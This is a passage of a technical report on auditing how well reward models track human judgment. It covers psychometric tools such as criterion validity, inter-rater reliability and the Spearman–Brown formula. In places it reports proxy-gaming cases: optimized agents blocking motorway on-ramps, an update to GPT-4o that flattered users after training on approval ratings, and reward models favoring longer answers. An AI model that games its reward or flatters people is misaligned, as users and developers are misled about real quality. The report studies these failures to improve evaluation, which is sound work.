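# Estimating how well a reward model tracks human judgment from small audit samples

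## Reward models, human audits and the quantities to be estimated

A reward model is a program trained to predict, as a numerical score, how much people would approve of a language model's response. Developers use these scores in place of human judgments because training a language model, or choosing among its answers, can take millions of judgments. In an audit, people rate a small set of responses, called the audit sample, and developers compare the ratings with the scores to find out how well the scores track human opinion. Psychologists have long had a similar problem with the tests employers use to select staff. The tests predict job performance imperfectly, the supervisors who rate that performance disagree with each other, and there are never many employees to check. Psychometrics, the statistics of such measurements, has formulas for this situation, and most of them also apply to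 reward models, though there are some pitfalls in using them.

### Training a reward model and using it

Training starts from comparisons. A person sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction: developers take a language model, add a small final layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the model until the preferred response in each pair tends to get the higher number. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links scores to choices. It makes the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depend only on the difference between their scores $r_A$ and $r_B$:

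$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that comparisons identify only differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A score of 4.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and the scores for two different prompts need not share a zero point. This is one reason for an audit to check whether scores and ratings rise and fall together, rather than whether they are equal.

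The finished reward model has two main uses. Both begin from a starting policy, which is the language model before any optimization against the reward model (a "policy" is a rule for producing responses). In best-of-n, the developer samples n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the language model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the developer repeatedly adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting policy.

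### How optimizing an imperfect score can lower quality

The rest of this report uses three statistical terms. The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from their mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it has the same units as the original numbers. The correlation between two sets of numbers is the average product of their paired values, after each value is expressed as the number of standard deviations it lies above or below its set's mean. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.

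Overoptimization means optimizing a reward model's score past the point where true quality stops rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of human judges, and found that quality rose at first and then fell.

Ordinary noise does not explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed (bell-shaped). Gao and colleagues show that expected quality then rises with the score at a fixed rate, the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, each extra point of score adds only half a point of expected quality, but optimizing for a higher score still never lowers it.

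A reward model can favor correct responses on average and still fail among the highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports scores for 10,000 responses to each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the spread of the scores suggested that incorrect ones may dominate the very top. A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose half of all responses are correct, with normally distributed scores of mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the incorrect half have normally distributed scores of mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The correlation between score and correctness is then 0.30, and keeping the higher-scoring of two responses raises the share of correct answers from 50% to about 59%. But above a score of 5, incorrect responses outnumber correct ones by nearly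 200 to 1, and keeping the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses gives a correct answer less than 1% of the time. An audit of 200 randomly drawn responses would contain, on average, less than one with a score above 5.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from outside language, using a traffic simulator in which average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive the way people do. Self-driving cars optimized for average speed blocked the motorway on-ramps, which sped up traffic already on the motorway but stopped the cars on the ramps altogether. Human drivers almost never block on-ramps, so data on human driving would not have revealed the problem. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n with an imperfect reward model also suffers from this kind of failure once n is large.

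### Two measures of distance from the starting policy

If problems occur on responses that the starting policy rarely gives, a natural precaution is to keep the optimized policy close to the starting one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the term "consensus recipe" for fixing in advance how far the optimized policy may move. Such a cap is an optimization limit, and stating one requires a measure of distance between the two policies.

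Write $\pi_0(y)$ for the probability that the starting policy gives response $y$, and $\pi(y)$ for the probability after optimization. The ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$ is the factor by which optimization has made that response more likely. Two common measures average this ratio in different ways, over responses drawn from the optimized policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],\qquad \chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-1\right]$$

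The first is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the second is the chi-squared divergence. Both are zero when the policy has not changed. Neither is strictly a distance, since swapping the two policies changes the value. Chi-squared gives much more weight to once-rare responses that have become far more likely. A response that has become 1,000 times more likely enters the KL average as 6.9 and the chi-squared average as 999. Laidlaw and colleagues prefer chi-squared for this reason, though standard practice in reinforcement learning is to penalize KL.

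For best-of-n both have simple formulas. Let $u$ be the fraction of the starting policy's responses that score below a given response. Best-of-n makes that response $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely as before, so the very top response becomes n times as likely. Averaging gives

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n},\qquad \chi^2=\frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1}$$

provided that no two responses tie. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, cite the KL expression as an upper bound in the general case.

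| n | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.29 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 7.26 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 31.3 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 127 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 499 |

In best-of-n sampling, KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n, and chi-squared divergence grows roughly as n/2. A limit on optimization can therefore be a value of n or the equivalent divergence. This conversion does not extend to reinforcement learning, which Gao and colleagues found requires a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

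### Few ratings, and noisy ones

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, used fewer than 20 human annotators. Together they labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs of responses a week, spending between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of 10 to 70 US cents per pair. At that pace, they would have needed roughly a century to label, in pairs, the nearly 29 million responses that a reward model scored for the tail-competition study.

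Human labels usually cost much more in total than the price per label suggests. On those figures, a few hundred labels would cost a few hundred dollars at most, but Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about half a million dollars. Such a contract involves negotiating instructions, calibrating annotators and throwing away part of the early batches. Gao and colleagues used a synthetic judge because enough human labels would have cost too much. An audit also describes only one reward model on one starting policy's responses to certain prompts, and its ratings may no longer apply when any of these changes.

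A consistency statistic that needs no human labels can miss a model's errors. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested a standard one on a tool related to reward models, a language model judge that marks answers against a checklist. The statistic was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on verdicts known to be free of error, even though the judge was wrong on 4.72% of its verdicts. Zhu concludes that a claim about the judge needs either gold labels, meaning verdicts treated as the standard, or a design that varies the judge. In an audit of a reward model, the gold labels are human ratings or preferences, which contain errors of their own.

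Those errors are large. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called one response only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 comparisons, which is hard to distinguish from chance. With so small a sample, the 68% could easily be off by ten points either way. These figures measure only how consistent people were with themselves, and disagreement between people adds to the error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that two reasonable annotators may disagree and that preference data are not ground truth in the way that answers to mathematics problems are.

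### Ratings as true score plus error

Classical test theory, the oldest branch of psychometrics, describes such noise with one equation. A rating $X$ is the sum of a true score $T$ and a random error $E$:

$$X = T + E$$

van der Ark, Emons and colleagues (2026), in *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation*, set out the standard version for tests. Imagine that a person could sit the same test again and again under identical circumstances. The person's true score is the average result over all those sittings, and the error is whatever separates one result from that average. In an audit the response takes the place of the person, and a rating by another member of the population of raters takes the place of another sitting. The true score of a response is then the average rating it would get from that whole population. The error includes slips and passing moods, and also the lasting tastes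 of whoever happened to do the rating.

Some consequences follow from the definition alone. The error averages zero and does not correlate with the true score, so the variances add:

$$\sigma_X^2=\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2$$

Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that is true-score variance, $\sigma_T^2/\sigma_X^2$. If ratings have a variance of 4 and true scores a variance of 3, reliability is 0.75. Auditors can't observe $T$ or $E$ separately, so they have to estimate reliability indirectly, for instance from how well raters agree.

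### What raters approve of and what the developer wants

Three quantities attach to every response, and they are easy to run together:

- $S$, the score from the reward model
- $T$, the true score, or average rating from the population of raters
- $Q$, the intended quality, which is what the developer wants the ratings to measure

The true score $T$ need not reflect the attribute that someone set out to measure. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024), in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, stress that classical test theory is a theory of measurement error. It applies even to a test whose questions all measure different things. If most raters like confident answers, a confident wrong answer has a high true score, and adding raters would only make the estimate of that score more precise. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), on the use of language models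 as judges, follows the usual convention of treating random errors as a matter of reliability and systematic errors as a matter of validity.

This gap showed in practice in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, after training that drew partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and endorsed almost anything they said, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Lambert reports in *Lecture 9* of a course on the subject that offline benchmarks had looked good and users in trials had preferred the new version, but expert testers had said it felt off. The update was an improvement as measured by average user approval, but it was not what the company wanted.

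An audit compares $S$ with ratings, so it can help estimate the correlation between $S$ and $T$. It does not measure how $T$ relates to $Q$, which matters even when $S$ and $T$ are highly correlated. If $S$ correlates 0.9 with $T$, and $T$ correlates 0.5 with $Q$, the correlation between $S$ and $Q$ can be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83.

### A running example

Later sections also use the following hypothetical audit. A developer samples 200 responses to one prompt from the starting policy. Two people rate each response independently, without seeing the reward model's scores. The scores correlate at 0.45 with a single rater's ratings, and the two raters' ratings correlate at 0.50 with each other.

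The 0.45 is the observed validity, the correlation between the reward model's scores and the gold labels as collected. The developer would rather know the correlation with true scores, since the raters' random errors are not a flaw in the reward model. The corrected validity is an estimate of that correlation, adjusted for rater noise and, where necessary, for how the audit sample was drawn. It has a margin of error because the 200 responses are only a sample.

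The developer then wants to use the reward model for best-of-n sampling, which selects high-scoring responses that are rare in an ordinary sample. With n = 100, the selected response is on average at about the 99th percentile of scores, but only two of the 200 audited responses come from the top 1%. The developer needs to know how valid the reward model is and how large an n that validity allows.

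## Criterion validity: agreement with which human judgment, and on which responses

The 0.45 in the running example is a correlation between a reward model's scores and one kind of human judgment, on one set of responses. Psychologists call such a figure a criterion validity, meaning how well a measure agrees with, or predicts, an outcome that matters in its own right (the criterion). An employer, for example, can check a selection test against job performance in two ways. It can give the test to current staff and compare their scores with their supervisors' ratings, which measures concurrent validity. Or it can test applicants, hire them, and compare their scores with their ratings a year later, which measures predictive validity.

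An audit of a reward model measures concurrent validity, because people rate responses from the starting policy. The developer cares more about predictive validity, meaning whether the score predicts quality after optimization. The gap between the two is probably wider than it is for hiring tests, because reinforcement learning changes the language model specifically to raise its score, while a year at work changes an employee for reasons that have little to do with the test.

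### What the ratings miss, and what they share with the score

Either kind of validity is only as informative as its criterion. Criterion deficiency means that the ratings miss part of the intended quality. Suppose quality is the sum of clarity and factual accuracy, which are independent and have equal variance, and the raters have no time to check facts, so they rate only clarity. A reward model that tracked clarity perfectly would correlate 1.0 with the ratings' true scores but only 0.71 with the intended quality.

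Criterion contamination means that the ratings share something irrelevant with the score. The classic case in hiring is a supervisor who has seen the test results and rates people accordingly, which is why the raters in the running example do not see the reward model's scores. Hiding the scores does not help, though, if the reward model learned its preferences from the same pool of raters. Say that length has nothing to do with quality, but the pool likes long answers. True scores correlate 0.8 with quality and 0.6 with length, the reward model's scores correlate 0.5 with quality and 0.87 with length, and nothing else affects either. The correlation between scores and true scores is then 0.92, although the scores correlate only 0.5 with quality. (Biases that raters share cause further trouble when auditors estimate reliability, which a later section covers.)

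OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update may be a real case of the training signal and the criterion sharing a source, since users supplied part of the signal and also gave the favorable verdict in trials. The expert testers' judgments were a different criterion.

Holding some labels back from training only partly protects against contamination. LM Arena, a company that collects public votes on language models' answers, trained a reward model on over five million human preference pairs and validated it against held-out human preferences (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *DualEval*). Such a check can show that a reward model hasn't merely memorized its training labels, but if similar voters supplied both sets, it can't separate quality from those voters' tastes. A public reward model agreed less well with the held-out preferences, which could mean that it is worse, or only that it was trained on other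 people's preferences. An auditor who suspects contamination can have outsiders, ideally experts with time to check facts, rate some of the same responses and see whether the validity drops.

### Accuracy, correlation and rank correlation

The observed validity in the running example is the Pearson correlation, which depends on how far apart the values are. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its rank, so only the order matters. Pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. Benchmarks mostly report pairwise accuracy. It requires only preferences, and the arbitrary zero point of the scores doesn't affect it when both responses answer the same prompt.

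When scores and ratings are jointly normal and the pairs are random, the Pearson correlation $r$ determines the other two. The accuracy, for example, is

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

| Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.30 | 0.29 | 60% |
| 0.45 | 0.43 | 65% |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 70% |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 86% |

An accuracy of 65% is only 15 points above chance, but it corresponds to the correlation of 0.45 in the running example. The conversion fails when the pairs are not random. Auditors who discard near-ties, or who pair good responses with deliberately bad ones, will get a higher accuracy from the same reward model.

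Pearson correlation and accuracy have opposite weaknesses. Stretching the top of the score scale can change the Pearson correlation, even though it leaves every best-of-n selection the same, because best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. Accuracy ignores the size of differences, so it counts misranking two nearly equal responses the same as misranking an excellent response and a harmful one.

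In practice the choice of index may matter little. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well each index predicted the quality of a language model after optimization. With five responses per prompt, the Pearson, Spearman and accuracy figures all had correlations of 0.66 to 0.69 with that quality. Accuracy with two responses per prompt did slightly worse, at about 0.64. Only a measure of calibration, or whether the probabilities implied by the scores match the actual frequencies, clearly failed, with a correlation below 0.2.

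### Ranking within a prompt and across prompts

The running example has a single prompt. A real audit covers many, and pooling them can produce a high correlation from a reward model that is useless for best-of-n. Here is a made-up case with three prompts and two responses to each:

| Prompt | Ratings of the two responses | Scores of the two responses |
|---|---|---|
| A (hard) | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| B (medium) | 4, 5 | 5, 4 |
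| C (easy) | 7, 8 | 8, 7 |

Across all six responses, scores and ratings correlate at 0.92. But of any two responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores the worse one higher, so best-of-2 would always pick the worse one. The 0.92 reflects only that the easy prompt gets better answers than the hard one, which doesn't help someone choose between two answers to the same prompt.

In general the pooled correlation is a weighted sum of two parts. Let $b_S$ be the share of the variance in scores that lies between prompts, and $b_X$ the same share for ratings. Then

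$$r_{\text{pooled}}=\sqrt{b_S\,b_X}\;r_{\text{between}}+\sqrt{(1-b_S)(1-b_X)}\;r_{\text{within}}$$

Here $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the prompts' average scores and their average ratings. To get $r_{\text{within}}$, auditors subtract each prompt's average from its scores and ratings and correlate what is left. In the made-up case both shares are 0.96, so the within-prompt correlation of −1 has little effect on the overall correlation.

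Real data can show much the same thing. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, LM Arena's voting website, and had GPT-5 score four responses of similar quality for each. The scores correlated at 0.47 with reference labels overall but at only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in scores and 81% of the variance in labels, so by the formula above, within-prompt agreement contributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47. Picking the top-scoring response gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

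Part of this failure is specific to such judges. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores, so two thirds of the pairs tied, whereas a reward model's scores are much finer-grained. The reference labels were also stored scores from an earlier dataset rather than fresh human ratings. But when Landesberg compared five judges on a smaller sample, the pooled correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for all of them (0.87 versus 0.70 for the best judge). Adding one deliberately unhelpful response per prompt raised the pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 without changing the judge's ability to tell similar responses apart.

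Pooling responses across prompts can also lower a reward model's measured correlation with human ratings. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) examined six reward models on HelpSteer2, a public set of human ratings. Between 34% and 64% of the variance in the models' scores lay between prompts, compared with essentially none of the variance in the human ratings. The between-prompt part of the formula then vanishes and the within-prompt part shrinks, so a reward model with a within-prompt correlation of 0.45 would show a pooled correlation of 0.27 to 0.37.

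The main concern was filtering training data, where comparisons between prompts matter. Developers often keep the highest-scoring responses from a pool that spans many prompts. The Poolwise protocol imitates this. It keeps a fixed fraction of a pool by score, averages the human ratings of the responses kept, and reports within-prompt accuracy separately. The main pool came from the original HelpSteer data and had 378 prompts with four responses each. One person had rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Keeping the top 30% by score gave an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the reward model. Random selection would have given 2.83, and selection by the ratings themselves 3.73.

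Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then subtracted a prompt average from each score, using twelve other responses to the same prompt that they had generated separately. This doesn't change the rankings within a prompt, so it cannot change best-of-n or pairwise accuracy. But the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six reward models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points, because the prompt averages had carried information about which prompts had better answers.

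In a further experiment they trained three versions of small reward models on HelpSteer ratings. One version learned the correct average rating for each prompt, another learned averages shuffled among the prompts, and the third learned only the differences within prompts. On 1,123 held-out prompts, the larger model had the best within-prompt accuracy when trained only on differences, at 76.1%, compared with 75.3% when trained with correct averages. But the version with correct averages selected responses that people had rated 0.12 points higher (95% interval 0.07 to 0.16). The smaller model showed the same reversal. A developer might therefore reasonably prefer one reward model for best-of-n and another for filtering data.

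Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that two of the models they scored have documented exposure to HelpSteer's ratings or to HelpSteer2's validation prompts, though nobody has confirmed which items the models saw. This exposure could inflate the agreement, but it would not explain why subtracting prompt averages lowers it.

The figure to report for best-of-n is the within-prompt correlation, measured on responses as similar to one another as those the starting policy produces. The 0.45 in the running example fits this description, but it covers only one prompt. The audit would have been more informative about the prompts users actually send if the developer had spread the 200 responses over 50 prompts.

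### Does agreement now predict quality after optimization?

Concurrent validity can be used to estimate how much selecting responses by score improves their ratings. If scores are roughly normal and the average rating rises linearly with score, keeping the higher-scoring of two responses raises the expected rating by 0.56 times the validity, in standard deviations of the ratings. A validity of 0.45 therefore gives a gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The audit supports this estimate only for similar prompts, raters and starting policies, and only for scores common enough to have appeared in the audit.

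To find out whether the agreement carries over to stronger optimization, researchers have mostly compared reward models. They measure how well each one agrees with some standard, optimize a language model against each, and check whether better agreement goes with better language models. This tests whether agreement ranks reward models correctly, but it does not show how far any one of them can be trusted.

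In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge the optimized models, which is rare because of the cost. They took nine reward models that did well on RewardBench, then the most widely used benchmark. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used its scores to form pairs of better and worse responses. They trained a separate copy of the same language model on each reward model's pairs, using direct preference optimization, which does not generate new responses during training. They then put the resulting models on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes in September 2024.

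The best of the nine trained models would beat the worst in only about 56% of votes. Four scored slightly below the starting model, by less than the margin of error. A reward model's accuracy on 16,038 human preference pairs was the best predictor of these results, with a correlation of 0.77 across the nine. Measuring that accuracy on the reward model's weaker categories of prompt predicted the results slightly better, perhaps because training exploits weak spots. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results.

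Rank correlation predicted almost nothing in Frick and colleagues' study. This seems to contradict what Wen and colleagues found, probably because the two studies ranked different things. Frick and colleagues used the reward model to rank 20 language models by average performance, then correlated that ranking with the human ranking of the same models. Averaging over thousands of responses hides the reward model's mistakes about individual responses, much as pooling prompts does.

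With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and this correlation was the best among many combinations of metric and category. The accuracy labels and the final votes also came from users of the same website, so shared tastes may explain some of the agreement. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final votes for style, the human-preference metrics predicted them slightly less well, while metrics based on answers that can be checked for correctness did as well as before.

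Wen and colleagues got around the small numbers by using no human judges. They trained ten reward models on the same data, reversing a different fraction of the labels for each, and used each model in turn as the true standard for the other nine. This gives 90 pairings, which are not independent. They then measured how much of the achievable improvement each imperfect reward model delivered. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this outcome under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

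Reward models of similar accuracy gave quite different results. If a score were quality plus independent normal noise, accuracy would determine how fast quality rises with the score. At 65% accuracy, quality would rise by about 0.2 points per point of score, at every level of the score. Some pairings of a reward model with a standard departed from this relationship. Quality hardly fell as n increased in best-of-n when one reward model was the standard, but with another as the standard it fell under nearly all the imperfect reward models, including some at least as accurate as those in the first case.

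Their results also help in choosing which prompts and responses to audit. Matching the prompts to the task helped under best-of-n. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with results in mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of prompt. Taking the test responses from the language model to be optimized, rather than from other models, did not consistently help. The quality of the responses mattered more. For PPO, the most informative pairs contained a high-quality response and a middling one, presumably because PPO moves the language model further toward high scores.

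Best-of-n and reinforcement learning differ most clearly in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to RewardBench. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 performance, averaged over seven tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. The correlation is high partly because the 113 models vary widely in quality.

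For PPO, Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models and found that the benchmark predicted performance much less well. It could identify weak reward models, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good language models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the language model. Malik and colleagues call these off-policy, meaning that they were built from a different base model than the starting policy or trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. A benchmark that scores only the reward model's choices cannot detect this mismatch, and the same reward models worked well in best-of-n.

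Later studies mostly confirm the weak link with reinforcement learning. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes the training of a family of reasoning models, reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily give a better language model, and that training with the smallest reward model tended to raise the score by making responses longer. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, gives rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. Both values are consistent with a ranking of just six reward models, and with six, neither is distinguishable from zero.

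*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing between responses. Their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on three benchmarks. The researchers used each to train the same language model, and the reward score rose steadily in both runs, but on independent tests one trained model kept improving while the other collapsed. On one benchmark, the reward model behind the collapse had the wrong reason for 59% of its correct choices, against 40% for the other. Across all the reward models tested, accuracy correlated between 0.22 and 0.38 with the results of training. A measure that also required sound reasons correlated above 0.9, but another language model judged the reasons, and with so few reward models a single collapse could account for much of that correlation.

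*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation, based on a simplified form of reinforcement learning in which a response influences training in proportion to how often the language model gives it. A wrong score therefore has little effect at first if the response is very rare or if the score is still below the language model's current average score. Giving a common bad response a middling score does more damage, since training can get stuck on it. Underrating a common but mediocre response can even help, because the language model may then move on to a better one sooner.

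Ordinary accuracy counts all these errors equally. Shang and colleagues devised a version that ignores a wrong ranking when the rejected responses score below the language model's average. They tested it with 13 reward models and four language models, again using a reward model as the ground truth. It usually predicted the gain from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A developer choosing between reward models with validities of 0.45 and 0.50 therefore has little reason to expect better reinforcement learning from the second. Sharing a base model with the starting policy may well help more than the extra 0.05 in validity.

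## Inter-rater reliability: how much of a human rating is signal

In the running example, the two raters' ratings correlated at 0.50. In classical test theory, this correlation estimates the reliability of one person's ratings. If the two people's errors are independent, their ratings have only the true score in common, so the covariance between the ratings is the true-score variance. Dividing it by the variance of the ratings gives the reliability. About half the variance in one person's ratings therefore comes from differences between the responses, and the rest is error.

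Datasets usually come with an index of agreement rather than this correlation, and different indices can give very different values for the same ratings.

### Indices of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of responses to which two raters gave the same rating. It makes no allowance for luck. Two people who each call 90% of responses acceptable, without reading any of them, will agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let $p_o$ be the observed agreement, and $p_e$ the agreement to expect if each rater handed out their usual mix of ratings at random. Then

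$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It can be very low even when raters almost always agree. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant should use remembered preferences, reports a check in which one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0.

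In a milder case, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalyzed ratings of news summaries on a seven-point scale. Pairs of raters gave identical ratings for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time, but a version of kappa was only 0.50 because most raters gave a 7 to most summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the low value an artifact of the skewed ratings, but it is still informative for an audit. Reliability is the share of variance in ratings that comes from real differences between responses. If nearly every response deserves a 7, the few differences in the ratings may be mostly error.

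Plain kappa treats a disagreement between 1 and 2 the same as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement by the distance between the two ratings, usually squared. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and the analyst chooses how to measure disagreement. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which the kappas do not allow, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter *Reliability*.

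The intraclass correlation starts from variances instead. Let $\sigma_T^2$ be the variance of true scores, $\sigma_R^2$ the variance in how severe raters are overall, and $\sigma_E^2$ the remaining error. *Intraclass correlations* (1979), a standard reference, distinguishes six forms. The main choice is whether to count differences in severity as error:

$$\text{consistency}=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2},\qquad \text{agreement}=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_R^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

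All these can differ widely. Suppose two raters judge four responses, and one gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4 while the other gives 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| Index | Value |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa (squared distances) | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared distances) | 0.71 |
| Intraclass correlation, agreement | 0.77 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 |

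### Which index a correlation needs

Auditors need a reliability figure to correct the observed validity for rater noise, as the next section explains. In the four-response case, any set of reward-model scores would correlate equally well with either rater's ratings, because adding a point to every rating does not change a correlation. The right index is therefore the intraclass correlation for consistency, which ignores the harsher rater's severity. *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2024) recommends this index for correlations whenever every rater has rated every response. It matches the classical definition of reliability, and in the running example it would be close to the 0.50.

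The answer changes if different people rate different responses. A response may then get a low rating because it is poor or because its rater is harsh, which lowers the correlation with the scores. If no two responses share a rater, all of the severity variance counts as error, and consistency and agreement are the same. Most large preference datasets fall in between, with raters who overlap on some responses. *Ill-structured measurement designs in organizational research* (2008) proposes a reliability estimate for this case, and ten Hove and colleagues build on it. The error includes a fraction of the severity variance, and that fraction grows as raters overlap less.

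Plain kappa is generally the wrong figure for correcting a correlation for rater reliability. It ignores how far apart two ratings are, and its value depends on where someone cuts the scale into categories. Suppose two people's ratings are normally distributed and correlate at 0.50. If each labels the better half of responses "good", their kappa is 0.33. If each labels only the best tenth "excellent", it is 0.25, although the raters are no worse. Correcting a correlation of 0.45 with either figure would overstate the validity. The exception is when labels have just two values and the two raters assign each label at the same rate. Kappa then equals the correlation between their labels and is the right reliability for a validity computed from those same labels.

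Weighted kappa with squared distances is safer. It is nearly the same as an intraclass correlation for agreement, so published values can serve as rough estimates of reliability if they describe the ratings the auditor is using.

### Averaging several raters

Averaging ratings leaves the true scores as they were and shrinks the error. If $\rho$ is the reliability of one rating and the raters' errors are independent, averaging $k$ of them divides the error variance by $k$. The reliability of the average is then

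$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Spearman and Brown published separately in 1910. In the running example, one rater has a reliability of 0.50, the average of two has 0.67, and the average of four has 0.80. To reach 0.90, the developer would need nine raters.

The formula predicts well in practice. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested it on a dataset in which 13 people had rated the similarity of 353 word pairs. Reliability was 0.590 for one person and 0.950 for the average of all 13. They then repeated the exercise twice with new raters to compare two averages of 13 directly. Single ratings from the two repetitions agreed at 0.574, from which the formula predicts 0.946 for the averages; the measured value was 0.940. Predictions based on only two ratings per word pair also stayed close to the measured reliability for averages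 of up to 13 ratings.

Wong and Paritosh know of no such formula for majority votes. An auditor who combines several raters' preferences by majority vote therefore has to measure the reliability of the result directly, for example by comparing the winners picked by separate groups of raters.

A reliability figure means little without the number of ratings it is based on, because averages are much more reliable than single ratings. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, reports reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975 for preferences aggregated over many people and estimated separately in random halves of the data. A single person's choice could be far noisier. In the running example, the observed validity of 0.45 came from one rater's ratings, so the matching reliability is 0.50. If the developer averages the two raters before computing the validity,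 the matching reliability is 0.67.

### Splitting the error between raters and occasions

Auditors sometimes ask the same person to rate a response twice, which measures that person's consistency rather than agreement between people. A rater who loves long answers will still love them next week. This preference makes the rater's two ratings agree more, but it is a source of error when estimating the average rater's judgment.

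Generalizability theory, an extension of classical test theory, deals with this by splitting the error according to its source. A split that fits the running example might look like this:

| Source of variance | Example | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | Everyone prefers one response to another | 4 |
| Raters | One rater is harsher on everything | 1 |
| Raters' tastes in responses | One rater favors long answers | 2 |
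| Occasions and remaining error | A slip, or a bad mood | 2 |

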